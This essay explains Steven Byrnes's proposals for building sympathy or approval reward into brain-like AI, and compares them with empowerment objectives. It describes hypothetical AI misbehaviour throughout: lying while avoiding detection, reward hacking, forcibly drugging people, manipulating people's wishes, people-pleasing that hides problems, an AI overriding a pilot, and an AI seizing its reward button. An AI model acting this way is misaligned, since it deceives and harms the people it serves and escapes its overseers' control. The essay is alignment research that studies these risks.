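# Compassion or approval: which social reward to build into brain-like AI

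## The two rewards and the AI they are meant for

Sympathy reward and approval reward are two proposed sources of motivation for a future artificial intelligence (AI). Under sympathy reward, the AI receives a positive signal when a person it cares about seems to feel good and a negative one when that person seems to feel bad. Approval reward works the same way but depends only on how the person seems to feel about the AI itself. Both names come from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes thinks that much human kindness and status-seeking comes from these two kinds of reward, and he wants to know whether programmers could build something like them into an AI.

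Byrnes is writing about brain-like AI, a hypothetical AI that learns and plans by the same broad methods as the human brain. In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), he asks how anyone could use such a system safely and calls this an open technical problem.

### A learner with a slot for its goals

Brain-like AI would be a kind of reinforcement learner, which tries things, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. It would also build a world model, a large store of learned patterns about what tends to follow what. A planner uses that model to think through possible actions before taking any, and a critic estimates how much reward each plan is likely to bring. Actual rewards correct the critic's estimates for as long as the system runs.

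The AI's goals depend on its reward function, the part that scores each moment as good or bad. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes the reward function as a slot in the source code that programmers can fill however they like, and he considers this choice by far their most important opportunity to influence how the AI turns out. Even a very simple reward function can have a large effect. Chen and Macosko (2026) point out in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the chess program AlphaZero developed all its superhuman strategy from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

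If the slot contains neither sympathy reward nor approval reward, nor anything else that serves the same purpose, Byrnes expects a ruthless AI that lies, cheats and steals whenever this helps it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. He argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) that an AI that founds companies and runs them for years cannot be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the rare actions that work. He thinks that in practice the explanation must be either imitation or search. A language model imitates: it learns to predict what people would do and does the same, taking on ordinary human decency along with the skills. A system that searches has desires about how the future should go and looks for whatever actions bring that future about. Brain-like AI works by search. If its objective is that a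 human be happy, it will consider drugging the human by force like any other plan. If its objective is not to lie, training actually punishes it for getting caught, so it learns to avoid getting caught.

Small versions of this already turn up. Chen and Macosko recall an AI that was supposed to learn a boat-racing game and found that it scored more by spinning in a circle, collecting power-ups, than by winning the race. Byrnes also has an argument from people. In *Two subsystems*, the third chapter of the 2022 series, he points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts and yet understand the world and themselves well enough. If general intelligence can do without those instincts in a human, a programmer can leave them out of an AI and still have an AI that works. (His evidence is partly a couple of sociopaths he got to know, so it is not much of a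 sample, but the argument needs only one clear case.)

The weaker link in the argument is whether anyone will build brain-like AI. Byrnes holds that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what humans have already worked out. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and doubts that they would develop new sciences, as humanity did, unless something in that world selected ideas by their results. Such selection would bring back search, and with it ruthlessness. One reader objected that a model that starts by imitating humans and is then trained further by reinforcement might still pursue human goals. The same reader raised the possibility that a good enough imitator would also imitate how people invent things. Adam Marblestone, who wrote a sympathetic account of Byrnes's work for the magazine Asterisk, grants that this picture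 of the brain has little relevance to AI safety if large language models turn out to suffice for general intelligence. Byrnes made his forecast in February 2026, and later developments are more likely to overturn it than any other part of his case. The comparison of the two rewards applies only if someone does build brain-like AI.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Most humans are not ruthless, even though they learn from reward and make plans. Byrnes attributes this to what is in the human reward function, so his engineering question about how to build AI became a question about the brain.

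Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output starts more or less random and becomes useful through experience. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome sets its wiring in advance, and Byrnes compares it to the dull, specific rules in tax software: if cold, get goosebumps; if under-nourished, feel hungry, reward the search for food, and put growth on hold. The steering part sends reward signals to the learning part, which is why a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts and a human's learns to get on with people, though the two cortices run rather similar learning algorithms.

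Recent atlases of the mouse brain give some support to the division. They show the greatest variety of cell types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum repeat a small number of types. Chen and Macosko interpret this as one system that grows by copying a general-purpose learner and another that grows by adding a special-purpose circuit for each new job. They count compassion among the innate drives of the steering part, alongside hunger and thirst. They also thank Byrnes for the inspiration, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. Anyone can check the cell counts, but these are evidence only for the two-part division, not for any account of how compassion works.

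Byrnes gives some ordinary words strict meanings in *Social drives 1* (2025). A reward is a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese sets off reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. An innate drive is the hardwired circuitry that produces these signals, and it is present before any learning. A desire is something the learner has come to want, such as a nap or world peace, because the thought of it was active just before a reward arrived and now seems good in itself. The learner drops a desire that stops predicting reward. A programmer can therefore write an innate drive directly, but desires have to come from training.

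This arrangement makes social drives hard to explain. Marblestone gives the example of making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist one admires. Shame follows at once, and on Byrnes's account it comes from the steering part, which has no concept of a scientist or of admiration. The cortex learns those concepts during a person's life, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will hold them. Byrnes's solution is a large set of small learning circuits, which he calls predictors or "thought assessors". Each one takes in activity from the cortex and learns to predict one reaction of the steering part. After a few frights, the predictor for alarm has linked alarm to the shape of a spider, the word "spider", and that corner of the basement, which lets learned ideas set off an innate reaction.

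### The compassion/spite circuit

With these parts in hand, Byrnes proposed a specific mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He calls it the compassion/spite circuit.

The process begins with a signal that amounts to "person here". Innate detectors in the brainstem can switch it on in response to a face, a human gait or a voice, and predictors learn to switch it on when you merely think of someone.

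The brain then briefly echoes what that person feels. The cortex's model of feelings is usually tied to signals from one's own body. Byrnes suggests that the "person here" signal breaks this link for a fraction of a second, letting the model settle into whatever fits the rest of one's thoughts, which are about the other person. If Zoe looks stressed, the concept of stress becomes active, and a predictor passes "stress" down to the steering part. This predictor learns only when attention is on one's own body, so it has learned what stress is like. If it had been learning during conversations with Zoe, it would have learned how Zoe makes one feel instead. Pleasure and displeasure work the same way. When the "person here" signal and the pleasure predictor are both active, the steering part has the information it needs, which is that somebody else seems to be feeling good.

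The echo is quick and involuntary, and involves much less than what people usually mean by empathy. It can lead to cruelty as easily as kindness, depending on the friend–enemy parameter, a value that the steering part attaches to each person. When the value is positive, the other person's pleasure produces positive reward and their displeasure produces negative reward. When it is negative, the signs flip, producing spite or delight in a rival's bad luck. Byrnes leaves open most of what sets the parameter, but suggests that one factor is being around when good things happen, which makes a person drift towards "friend".

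Last, the circuit scales its output by arousal, the jolt of bodily alertness that a person triggers. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but a frown from the boss lands harder, because more seems to be at stake. As a rough formula:

reward ≈ arousal × friend (+1) or enemy (−1) × how good the other person seems to feel

If the boss triggers three times as much arousal as the neighbour, the same frown is three times as unpleasant coming from the boss. Coming from an enemy, it would be mildly pleasant. Byrnes draws a wiring diagram but writes no equation, and he thinks plain multiplication is too simple because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

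Byrnes derives the desire to be liked from the same circuit by looking at when it fires most strongly. Strong triggers include eye contact, a face turning towards you, and someone walking up to say hello. In each case, the other person is thinking about you. A learner that gets most of its rewards at such moments will come to want other people to feel good about it in particular, while one that gets most of its rewards from noticing people who are busy with something else will come to want them to feel good in general. Byrnes uses this to explain why some people seem to care far more about admiration than about welfare, and others the reverse, even though they all have the same circuit. He guesses, without having checked, that people who are hard to arouse lean towards admiration.

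The friend–enemy parameter and the direction of the other person's thoughts together give four cases, which Byrnes named in *Social drives 1*:

| | They are not thinking of me | They are thinking of me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval reward: it feels good when they think well of me and bad when they think ill of me |
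| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: it feels good when they suffer and bad when they are happy | Provocation reward: it feels good to annoy them and pick fights |

These names describe groups of situations in which reward arrives, not four separate organs. Byrnes suspects that the friend row and the enemy row depend on different groups of cells, while the two columns are one mechanism operating in two kinds of everyday situation. For an AI he would leave out the enemy row, most simply by fixing the friend–enemy parameter at a positive value. But he thinks leaving a major emotion out of the AI altogether might interfere with the echo, which uses one's own feelings to read other people's.

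### How firm the hypothesis is

Nobody has identified the cell groups that this circuit requires. Byrnes's best guess for the "person here" signal is one of the many small clusters in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and he places the friend–enemy parameter only in the "medial hypothalamus somewhere". His confidence falls as the theory gets more specific. He considers the two-part brain and the predictors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the trick with attention, and calls the compassion/spite circuit itself "much more new and speculative" and at best too simple. Animal evidence does little to settle whether the circuit is right. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats will free other rats from restraints, but only where they feel friendly towards them. That would fit the circuit, but Byrnes admits it would equally fit something cruder, such as an innate reward for hearing another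 rat squeak happily. A direct test would start from a face detector in the brainstem, trace which cells it connects to, and study those one at a time.

The theory has also changed a good deal in four years. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of the 2022 series, already contains the puzzle about learned concepts and the idea of a brief echo, but there the echo comes from simple overlap. Watching a man take a punch in the stomach activates some of the same concepts as taking one yourself, so you wince a little. The account based on attention replaced this in 2024. In the 2022 chapter, the wish to be liked was a drive that needed its own explanation, and Byrnes then believed that we want a person's approval to the extent that we admire that person. He now thinks it depends on arousal, because this fits everyday experience better; a boss one only mildly admires can still make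 one's day. In June 2026 he added a note at the top of an intermediate essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading. The four-way table dates from November 2025, and he did not directly address what an AI should get until the 2026 *Notes*. The revisions have mostly made the theory simpler, which counts somewhat in its favor. But so far it has passed only tests of whether it rings true, and a designer should treat it more as a source of ideas for a reward function than as a finding about the brain.

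### Reward from thought alone

In Byrnes's model, a thought alone can trigger reward, whereas in most reinforcement learning in AI, reward depends on what happens in the environment. For example, if you realise that a confusing remark someone important made an hour ago was a compliment, you get the reward immediately, even if you are alone.

In *Social drives 1* he uses the example of a spider to explain why a brain might work this way. The genome can build a crude detector for a large spider in the field of view, and the detector can produce negative reward. It cannot build one for a spider that is nearby but out of sight, because no pattern on the retina corresponds to that situation. If the reward function responded only to visible spiders, the learner would at first also dislike knowing about a hidden one, since the two situations have so much in common. But the hidden spider never brings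 any punishment, so a good learner would stop minding it and would learn to close its eyes when it saw a spider.

The predictors prevent this, because their output feeds into the reward function. They have learned to link thoughts of spiders with alarm, so they trigger alarm for the hidden spider too. The learner then gets a real negative reward for merely believing the spider is there, so closing its eyes no longer helps. In the same way, sympathy reward can respond to a friend who is suffering in another country, and approval reward to the thought of what a friend would say if she knew. Both rewards could therefore influence what an agent does when no one is present to react, which matters a great deal if the agent is an AI that spends most of its time unobserved. It is unclear whether that influence would last, since the predictors are themselves learned.

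### Wanting an outcome and wanting to act well

These rewards can produce two kinds of desire. An outcome desire, which Byrnes calls "consequentialist", is a wish for the future to be a certain way, and an agent with such a desire chooses whatever brings that future about. A conduct desire, which he calls "virtue-ethics-y", is a wish to act or be a certain way now, such as being honest in this conversation whatever the consequences. The argument about ruthlessness applies to an agent that has only outcome desires, since such an agent will lie whenever lying helps bring about the future it wants. In the *Notes*, Byrnes associates sympathy reward mainly with outcome desires and approval reward with a mixture of both kinds, and he rests much of his hope on the conduct desires in that mixture.

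His hope needs approval reward to produce the right conduct, but an obvious risk is that it produces people-pleasing instead. A considerate agent takes account of other people's interests and wishes even when they cannot see it and will give no credit. A people-pleasing agent acts so as to be liked or praised, and will flatter or conceal where this works better than real help. On most days the two are hard to tell apart. Say a neighbour is looking after your flat while you are away. Either sort will water the plants and bring in the post. Then one morning the neighbour finds that the fridge has been off for a day and a half, though the food looks fine. A considerate neighbour throws out the chicken and tells you, even though you will be annoyed about the waste and may wonder who knocked the plug. A people-pleasing neighbour switches the fridge back on, wipes up the puddle and says nothing,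 and you sincerely thank them for the spotless kitchen.

If the only reward signal is how the owner seems to feel about the neighbour, the second neighbour gets more reward. Byrnes sees the same difficulty with honesty. An AI is honest on only some of the occasions when a person approves of it, so he expects "coming across as honest" to be easier to learn than honesty itself.

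## Rewarding an AI for other people's wellbeing

Sympathy reward depends on how other people feel, regardless of who gets the credit. If a neighbour looking after your flat cared only about how you feel and found spoiled chicken in the fridge, they would throw it away, because food poisoning would make you miserable. But they might also replace it and never tell you, because hearing about it would only annoy you. Sympathy reward gives an agent a reason to look after people, but much less reason to tell them the truth or ask what they want.

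### What the reward produces

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes treats the wish to relieve suffering as the obvious good effect of sympathy reward. A friend's pain is unpleasant to think about, so ending it is a relief. After helping, people often feel better than they did before they noticed the problem. Sympathy reward alone can't explain this, because ending the friend's suffering only returns the signal to zero. Byrnes attributes the extra good feeling to approval reward.

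Byrnes also traces part of morality to sympathy reward. On his account, people reasoning about ethics consider various thoughts and notice which ones feel appealing, and the principle that we should prevent any sentient being from suffering feels right in large part because the thought of suffering is unpleasant. An AI with this reward could therefore adopt a general principle that leads it to care about people it will never meet. In the 2016 book *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued for a "rational compassion" that has nothing to do with empathy. Byrnes agrees with most of Bloom's practical advice, such as being more impartial and weighing costs against benefits, but thinks rational compassion grows largely out of empathic compassion.

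### Five ways to miss someone's suffering

A person can suffer without setting off the reward, and Byrnes lists five ways this happens:

1. The agent isn't thinking about the person at all.
2. The agent is thinking about them, but the "person here" signal stays off. Perhaps its attention is on a deformity and not on the face, or it sees the person as a sort of automaton.
3. The agent regards the person as an enemy, so their pain feels good.
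4. The person seems unimportant, so they trigger little arousal.
5. The agent believes the person is doing fine when they aren't.

Every item on the list relieves the agent of negative reward, just as helping someone does. This gives the agent an incentive that would remain even if better perception prevented most of the mistakes.

Putting invented numbers into the rough formula given earlier shows how close the competition is. The formula, friend value × arousal × the other's estimated feeling, simplifies Byrnes's verbal model. Here, friend value ranges from −1 to +1, arousal from 0 to 1, and feeling from −10 to +10.

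| What happens | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A good friend is in agony | 0.8 × 0.5 × (−10) | −4 |
| The agent helps, and the suffering falls to −2 | 0.8 × 0.5 × (−2) | −0.8 |
| The friend comes to seem unimportant | 0.8 × 0.1 × (−10) | −0.8 |
| The agent persuades itself that the friend is coping | 0.8 × 0.5 × (−2) | −0.8 |
| The agent thinks about something else | the circuit doesn't fire | 0 |
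| The friend comes to seem like an enemy | −0.8 × 0.5 × (−10) | +4 |

Helping a friend in trouble brings exactly the same reward as shrugging off the trouble, but takes an afternoon. Looking away altogether brings more reward than either, and deciding that the friend deserved the trouble brings the most. Byrnes thinks people use all of these strategies, usually without noticing, through motivated reasoning. When a reader asked how anyone feels compassion for an enemy, he replied that whether we see someone as a friend or an enemy depends partly on which of their qualities we attend to, and that we tend to pick the view that feels better.

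A designer can keep the AI from treating people as enemies by fixing the friend value above zero, as Byrnes suggests, and could presumably set a minimum for arousal too. Attention and belief are harder to constrain, because an agent wouldn't be much use if it couldn't choose what to think about or revise its opinion of how people are doing.

This is consistent with the spider example, in which closing one's eyes brought no relief. Looking away from a person works when the agent also stops thinking about them. An agent that planned to avoid knowing about a friend's suffering would run into the spider problem again, because it would have to imagine the friend still suffering, which is unpleasant. Byrnes relies on something similar in the *Notes*, where he says that the trick is to point the reward at the belief that others are happy. But attention can also drift without a plan. Each time the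 agent's thoughts happen to move off the friend, it feels a little better, and a learner picks up habits from such rewards.

Byrnes finds it puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend, and he offers several explanations. Approval reward makes it pleasant to imagine oneself as a compassionate person, anxiety draws attention back to whatever is worrying, and people also have love and an innate drive to think about one another. An AI with only sympathy reward would have none of these influences, so judging by human kindness would probably lead us to overestimate how well the reward would work alone. Experiments described later examine how often people avoid empathy despite these influences.

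### Who counts as somebody

Concern can also go to things that don't warrant it. Byrnes gives a silly example, a campaign for the welfare of teddy bears, and a serious one, Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and tried to help it. Byrnes offers no opinion on whether insects feel anything, but if they don't, people who campaign for them are wasting their time and money. He calls these cases "false positives" only relative to what a designer hoped for, and doesn't claim that there is an objective list of beings who matter.

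The innate detectors reliably lead people to care about their families but not about bacteria. Between those extremes, learning and motivation determine what people care about. Someone who sees bees as little automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that all their friends have started to care. The boundary of what people care about may have moved a long way in the past. Byrnes speculates that until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC, realistic images generally seemed alive to adults in the Near East, who fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other idols.

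An AI's programmers could choose its detectors, but they would have much less control over which things it learned to care about. The AI might care about too few things and be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or care about too many and give teddy bears resources it could have used to help humans.

In theory, sympathy reward also gives an agent an incentive to see anything that looks happy as a person, so that it can share the happiness. Byrnes struggles to think of human examples and considers the effect minor. It might matter more in an AI that could manufacture happy-looking things, since producing smiling dolls would take far fewer resources than keeping a city of people happy.

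### Help that goes wrong

Even when the reward responds to the right person's wellbeing, the AI can give the wrong help. Byrnes points out that people tend to assume others share their tastes, so sympathy can lead them to want others to be in situations they would enjoy themselves, especially if they aren't socially attentive. An AI that hated uncertainty might schedule every day of a seaside holiday that you wanted to leave unplanned. If this mistake came from a false belief about what you like, a clever AI could be expected to correct it after seeing a few people disappointed. But in the *Notes*, Byrnes leans towards thinking that a related human habit, the urge to share one's own enthusiasms, comes from cross-talk between thoughts and involves no false belief. If sympathy works the same way, more knowledge would not remove the problem.

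Sympathy also favours whoever is in view. An agent that is strongly moved by one person's distress may help that person at someone else's expense, or make them feel better today but leave them worse off next month. Byrnes thinks this is the main thing *Against Empathy* gets right. One reader of *Social drives 1* added that compassion doesn't grow with the number of victims, and often fades to numbness unless one of them becomes vivid. Byrnes replied that a news report of a distant earthquake is several steps removed from the faces and voices that trigger the circuit directly. His explanation is plausible, but the same insensitivity would be a serious defect in an AI whose decisions affect millions of people it never sees. General principles could make up for some of this, provided that the AI has learned them and gives them more weight than its sympathy for the person in front of it.

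If an AI cares about how people feel, they can influence it with feelings they have or feelings they convincingly fake. Byrnes notes that this also gives people a reason to work themselves up into real feelings. If an AI with sympathy reward were widely used, its users would learn that it helps distressed people first, and people who suffer quietly would lose out.

### Pleasure by force

Byrnes's most serious objection is to what the AI might do if it succeeded. It would want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, and ordinary human life is not a very efficient way to achieve that. In the *Notes*, he imagines a superintelligence that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kills everyone and fills the universe with "hedonium", a hypothetical form of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He grants that this is not the worst possible future, but thinks the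 vast majority of people would not want it.

People would object, and sympathy reward makes their distress unpleasant for the AI. But it gives a refusal no weight beyond the distress that comes with it. In the invented units above, the AI loses 4 points if a friend fights the straps in misery for an hour. Once the drug takes hold and the friend's feeling rises to +10, the AI gains 4 points every hour. It breaks even after two hours, out of about 438,000 hours in fifty years.

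People feel milder versions of the same pull. Byrnes says sympathy gives us some motivation to put unhappy people into "experience machines" (imaginary devices that supply a perfect simulated life) against their wishes, to step in when someone is struggling with something they find meaningful, or to slip a perfect antidepressant into a sad friend's drink. He counts the lobotomies of the 20th century as a historical example. People mostly don't do such things, he says, because approval reward counteracts the motivation.

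The step from the reward to the desire is less certain than the rest. An AI that grew up on ordinary kindness might come to want the things that preceded its rewards, such as cheering people up and cooking for them, without ever wanting people's pleasure for its own sake. But in Byrnes's account, the AI never stops learning. The first time a capable planner thinks of a world full of blissful people, the thought produces a large reward, and the AI acquires a new desire. Arousal complicates this a little, since sedated people might trigger less of it than a laughing crowd would, but then the AI would look for a drug that keeps people laughing.

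### Satisfied preferences instead of felt pleasure

The heroin drip follows from rewarding the AI for the pleasure people feel. If the AI were instead rewarded when people got what they wanted, whether or not they enjoyed it, the drip would count as a failure from the start, because most people don't want to be strapped to a table, however blissful it would feel. The same goes for the drugged drink and the experience machine. To that extent, the argument does depend on which quantity the programmers choose.

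The AI could also take a different shortcut by changing what people want, which is often easier than giving them what they want. If it brainwashed everyone into wanting only things that are easy to provide, it could satisfy them completely. Designers could rule this out by counting only the preferences people had before the AI influenced them, but people also change their minds for good reasons, such as learning something or growing up. Byrnes describes a related dilemma in the *Notes*. If designers lock in certain values, they prevent moral growth and build something brittle, but if they don't, they can't predict what the AI will eventually want. People's wishes for the distant future are also mostly unformed, so there may be no definite preferences for the AI to satisfy.

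Preferences are also harder to build in. Byrnes has ideas about how to make a brain-like AI optimise for something concrete, for something a signal can check immediately, or for people's feelings, but not for what people would want if they knew more. A reward for preferences would remove the AI's incentive to give people heroin, but the larger danger would remain: a powerful optimiser can change the people whose states determine its score.

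### Rewarding other people's power

Another proposal is to reward the AI for what people are able to do. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, takes the idea from a measure that Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. An agent's empowerment is the greatest amount of information its actions can carry into the later state of the world:

empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

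Here I stands for mutual information, which is how much you learn about one thing by knowing the other, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. A woman in a room with four unlocked doors, each leading somewhere different, has two bits of empowerment because her choice determines which of four states comes next. If someone locks all the doors, her empowerment drops to zero.

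Cannell argues that almost every long-term goal is easier to reach with health, money, knowledge and freedom, so an AI that gives people more of these will help them without needing to know their goals. This addresses the heroin drip problem, because someone strapped to a table can affect almost nothing and so scores close to zero, as does someone who is dead.

In a small-scale test that Cannell describes, Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques trained an assistant in a simple grid world to keep as many states as possible within reach of a second agent, the leader. The assistant never learned the leader's goal. It opened a door for the leader, and when it planned far enough ahead, it also moved out of the way so that the leader could reach a prize at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because the leader would have few options inside.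 In a game of tag, assistants that protected the leader's choices did better than assistants trained directly on the task. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the idea to language models. The assistant continues a piece of work only while the continuation is highly predictable, so it handles the obvious parts and leaves the real choices to the user.

The most careful version is in Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They think Klyubin's measure is too far from what people mean by power, so they start from goals. A goal is any set of states that a person might conceivably want the world to be in. For each goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. It squares these probabilities, adds them up over all possible goals and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who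 can be sure of reaching any one of eight goals has three bits of power. Squaring favours reliability, so four goals with even odds count for as much as one certain goal.

An AI that gives one person more power can easily take it from another, so Heitzig and Potham also define a total for a whole population. It is −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power), where the sum runs over everyone and ξ sets how strongly the total penalises inequality. With ξ at 1, two people with four bits each give a total of 3. If one has seven bits and the other has one, the total falls to about 1, although they still have eight bits between them. This directs the AI's attention to the people with little power, rather than to whoever is vivid, as sympathy reward does. Heitzig and Potham argue that such an AI would also follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. So far they offer derivations and stylised examples,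 and leave the experiments to a companion paper.

Whether an AI with this target would be tempted to avoid thinking about people who need help depends on how it acquires the target. Byrnes pointed out in the comments on Cannell's essay that if the thought of a helpless person is unpleasant, an agent can help that person, stop thinking about them, or stop counting them as a person. Cannell answered that he did not mean a learned reaction of this sort. Empowerment would be the AI's basic objective, which it would calculate from its predictions of the future. This answers part of the objection, because a plan that leaves someone helpless scores badly whether or not the AI dwells on it afterwards. But the AI has to find the people in its learned world model to make this calculation, and Cannell agrees that this is a fundamental problem and has only a vague guess about how the brain solves it.

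The other complaint in those comments was that people often want to use up their power. Money is worth having because you can spend it, but an AI that maximises your options would favour saving. One reader cited *Assistance via Empowerment*, a 2020 paper in which an AI copilot helped human players land a spacecraft in a video game. With a moderate weight on empowerment, the copilot made the craft easier to control. With too much, it overrode the pilot and hovered, since a craft on the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell called this a matter of tuning and said that the game was too short for the argument to apply. Another reader, JenniferRM, asked what the AI would do if she decided to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell replied that an AI working only for her empowerment would never want her to give up, and later argued that any properly aligned AI would prevent suicide. He conceded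 that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want and that the AI would have to learn the short-term part from human values, hence the "(almost)" in his title. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because the AI would again have to find out what people want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether "empowerment" has a usable definition

Byrnes also asked Cannell to compare two cases. In one, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to you on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing you to seek power more eagerly. You are more powerful on Tuesday in both cases, and Byrnes couldn't see how the formula would distinguish between them. Cannell thought the AI would not bother brainwashing you because it would be so much better than you at producing wealth.

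Four years later Byrnes returned to the problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). An AI that empowers people has to avoid manipulating them, which requires a definition that separates manipulation from good advice. He thinks our everyday concept of manipulation assumes that free will causes our actions but has no causes itself. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act to Bob's will and say Bob manipulated him. But Ahmed's wishes always have causes, including his upbringing, his hormones and the last person he talked to. The better an AI can predict him, the less sense it makes to single out some of his wishes as truly his own. Byrnes compares such an AI to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who has no concept of letting the rocks fulfil themselves.

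Byrnes considers the available substitutes and rejects each one. Penalising the AI for any change in what a person wants, compared with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, would also penalise it for giving them true information, because that changes what people want too. He objects to building an AI with no stake in what people end up wanting because nobody can explain a new and difficult idea without caring whether the listener understands it, and beliefs and desires are too entangled for the AI to care about one and ignore the other. He adds that people who get good at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership, and he expects that an AI could do the same while it gradually persuaded humanity to adopt its views.

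Several readers thought this went too far. One pointed out that you can describe deception without mentioning free will: one party causes another to believe something false, and the other then acts in ways that serve the first. Byrnes accepted that parts of the concept can survive, and said he mainly wanted people to stop assuming that a precise definition exists. Another reader argued that some cases are clear, such as therapy that someone has agreed to. A third replied that quite a few people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated. Cannell granted that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential, and said every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

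Cannell is right that the problem isn't unique to empowerment, but that doesn't help a designer who chose empowerment to escape it. Heitzig and Potham's measure does remove one motive, because it counts what a person could achieve under every possible goal, so the AI gains nothing just by changing the person's goal. But the AI also loses nothing by doing so, and it may still have a reason to talk people out of choices that would leave them with fewer options. For an assistant of modest ability, a rough line between advice and manipulation, with people judging the doubtful cases, would probably be good enough. Byrnes is worried about a far more capable optimiser, which would search for whatever the line fails to forbid.

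Another option Byrnes lists is to leave manipulation undefined and have the AI learn which kinds of interaction people consider good or bad, since most manipulation should count as bad. He doubts that this would hold if the AI could slowly shift people's judgment. This option would also steer the AI by what people approve of, which is what the approval reward is for.

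## Rewarding an AI for other people's regard

Approval reward depends on how other people seem to feel about the agent. People tend to resent help they didn't want, so this reward gives the agent a reason to find out what they do want. Sympathy reward mostly fails to provide that reason. But under approval reward, the agent can also earn reward by pleasing people in ways that don't help them.

### Credit, prestige and norms

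The most direct effect of this reward is that people want credit and dread blame. If you mend a friend's bicycle, she is happy and thinking about you at the same time, which is when Byrnes's circuit fires most strongly. He says we call this motivation a desire to help when it goes well, but it can also lead people to pretend they haven't noticed a problem, compete for credit, make bad news sound better than it is, or lie.

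A friend can also be glad to see you when you haven't done anything for her. Being liked and admired therefore becomes attractive in itself, and people pursue prestige. This can lead someone to get very good at something that others value. It can also turn into plain status-seeking, which Byrnes lists in the *Notes* with teenage angst and bloodlust as traits an AI should probably not have. (He attributes dominance, where people get their way because others fear them, to a separate drive.)

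Approval reward also makes people want to live in a way that would impress their "friends and idols", Byrnes's shorthand for people who count as friends and trigger a lot of arousal. This desire explains why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore the norms of 40-year-olds, or make a show of breaking them. People can also gain approval by enforcing norms. If the people you admire value honesty, they will associate you with it when they see you being honest or criticising a liar. The same motive can help keep a profession honest, but it can also lead you to mock a stranger's skinny jeans because your friends wear baggy ones.

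### How approval becomes pride

Much of Byrnes's hope for approval reward depends on how it affects a person's self-image. When you picture yourself as someone with a bad knee, rather than just feeling the pain, you are seeing yourself from the outside. Byrnes thinks such thoughts are closely tied to how you look to other people. If you think of yourself doing something your friends admire, you get a little of the reward that their actual admiration would bring.

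Imagining other people's approval is much less rewarding than receiving it, but the reward is immediate and takes only a slight shift of attention, so people learn to do it constantly. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day, or about once every six seconds of waking life. The feeling they get from it is sometimes called pride.

He reports that when someone important to him compliments a blog post, he gets a strong urge to reread it, and that it took him a long time to see why. He now thinks he is faintly imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it. The example makes the habit believable, but if the imagining is faint enough for him to have overlooked it, nobody can count it by introspection, and the figure of 10,000 is a guess.

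The last step is from pride to what a person wants to want. Suppose you like both reading in bed and walking alone. If your friends all praise the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, you will probably come to see walking as what you really want and reading as a bad habit. Among bookish friends, you would probably come to see them the other way round. Byrnes thinks we count a desire as our own when it seems good in a thought about ourselves, and that approval reward strongly influences which of those thoughts seem good. He expects the division between desires you count as your own and those you don't to predict what you use willpower for, and what you would change about yourself if a drug could do it.

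So far, admiration for a person has come first and the desire has followed. In the *Notes*, Byrnes calls this the "person-first" route and adds a "desire-first" one. On the first route, Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because his best friends are connoisseurs. On the second, he might already love wine, get excited when he sees someone else enthusing about it, and come to admire that person. Approval reward then makes him proud of being the sort of person his new idol would like.

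Byrnes thinks the desire-first route may also depend on a habit of attributing one's own feelings to others. He illustrates this with the behaviour of a real eight-year-old, using invented dialogue. The boy begs Byrnes to watch him beat the boss in a videogame. Byrnes says both before and after watching that he doesn't care, but the boy beams and thanks him. Because winning excites the boy, he associates the same excitement with whoever is watching, and so he gets approval reward despite Byrnes's stated indifference. An AI that made this mistake could be just as sure that people were delighted with it.

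### The robot and the secret button

A programmer could try to get the same result much more easily by secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following rules. Byrnes considers this in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He thinks the robot would only come to want someone to notice it following the rules, rather than take pride in following them, and would be ruthless and deceptive underneath.

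The button has to be secret because a robot that knew about it would want the button itself. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes compares such a button to an addictive drug, because after a few presses the AI wants you to press it again. He expects the AI would eventually try to seize the button.

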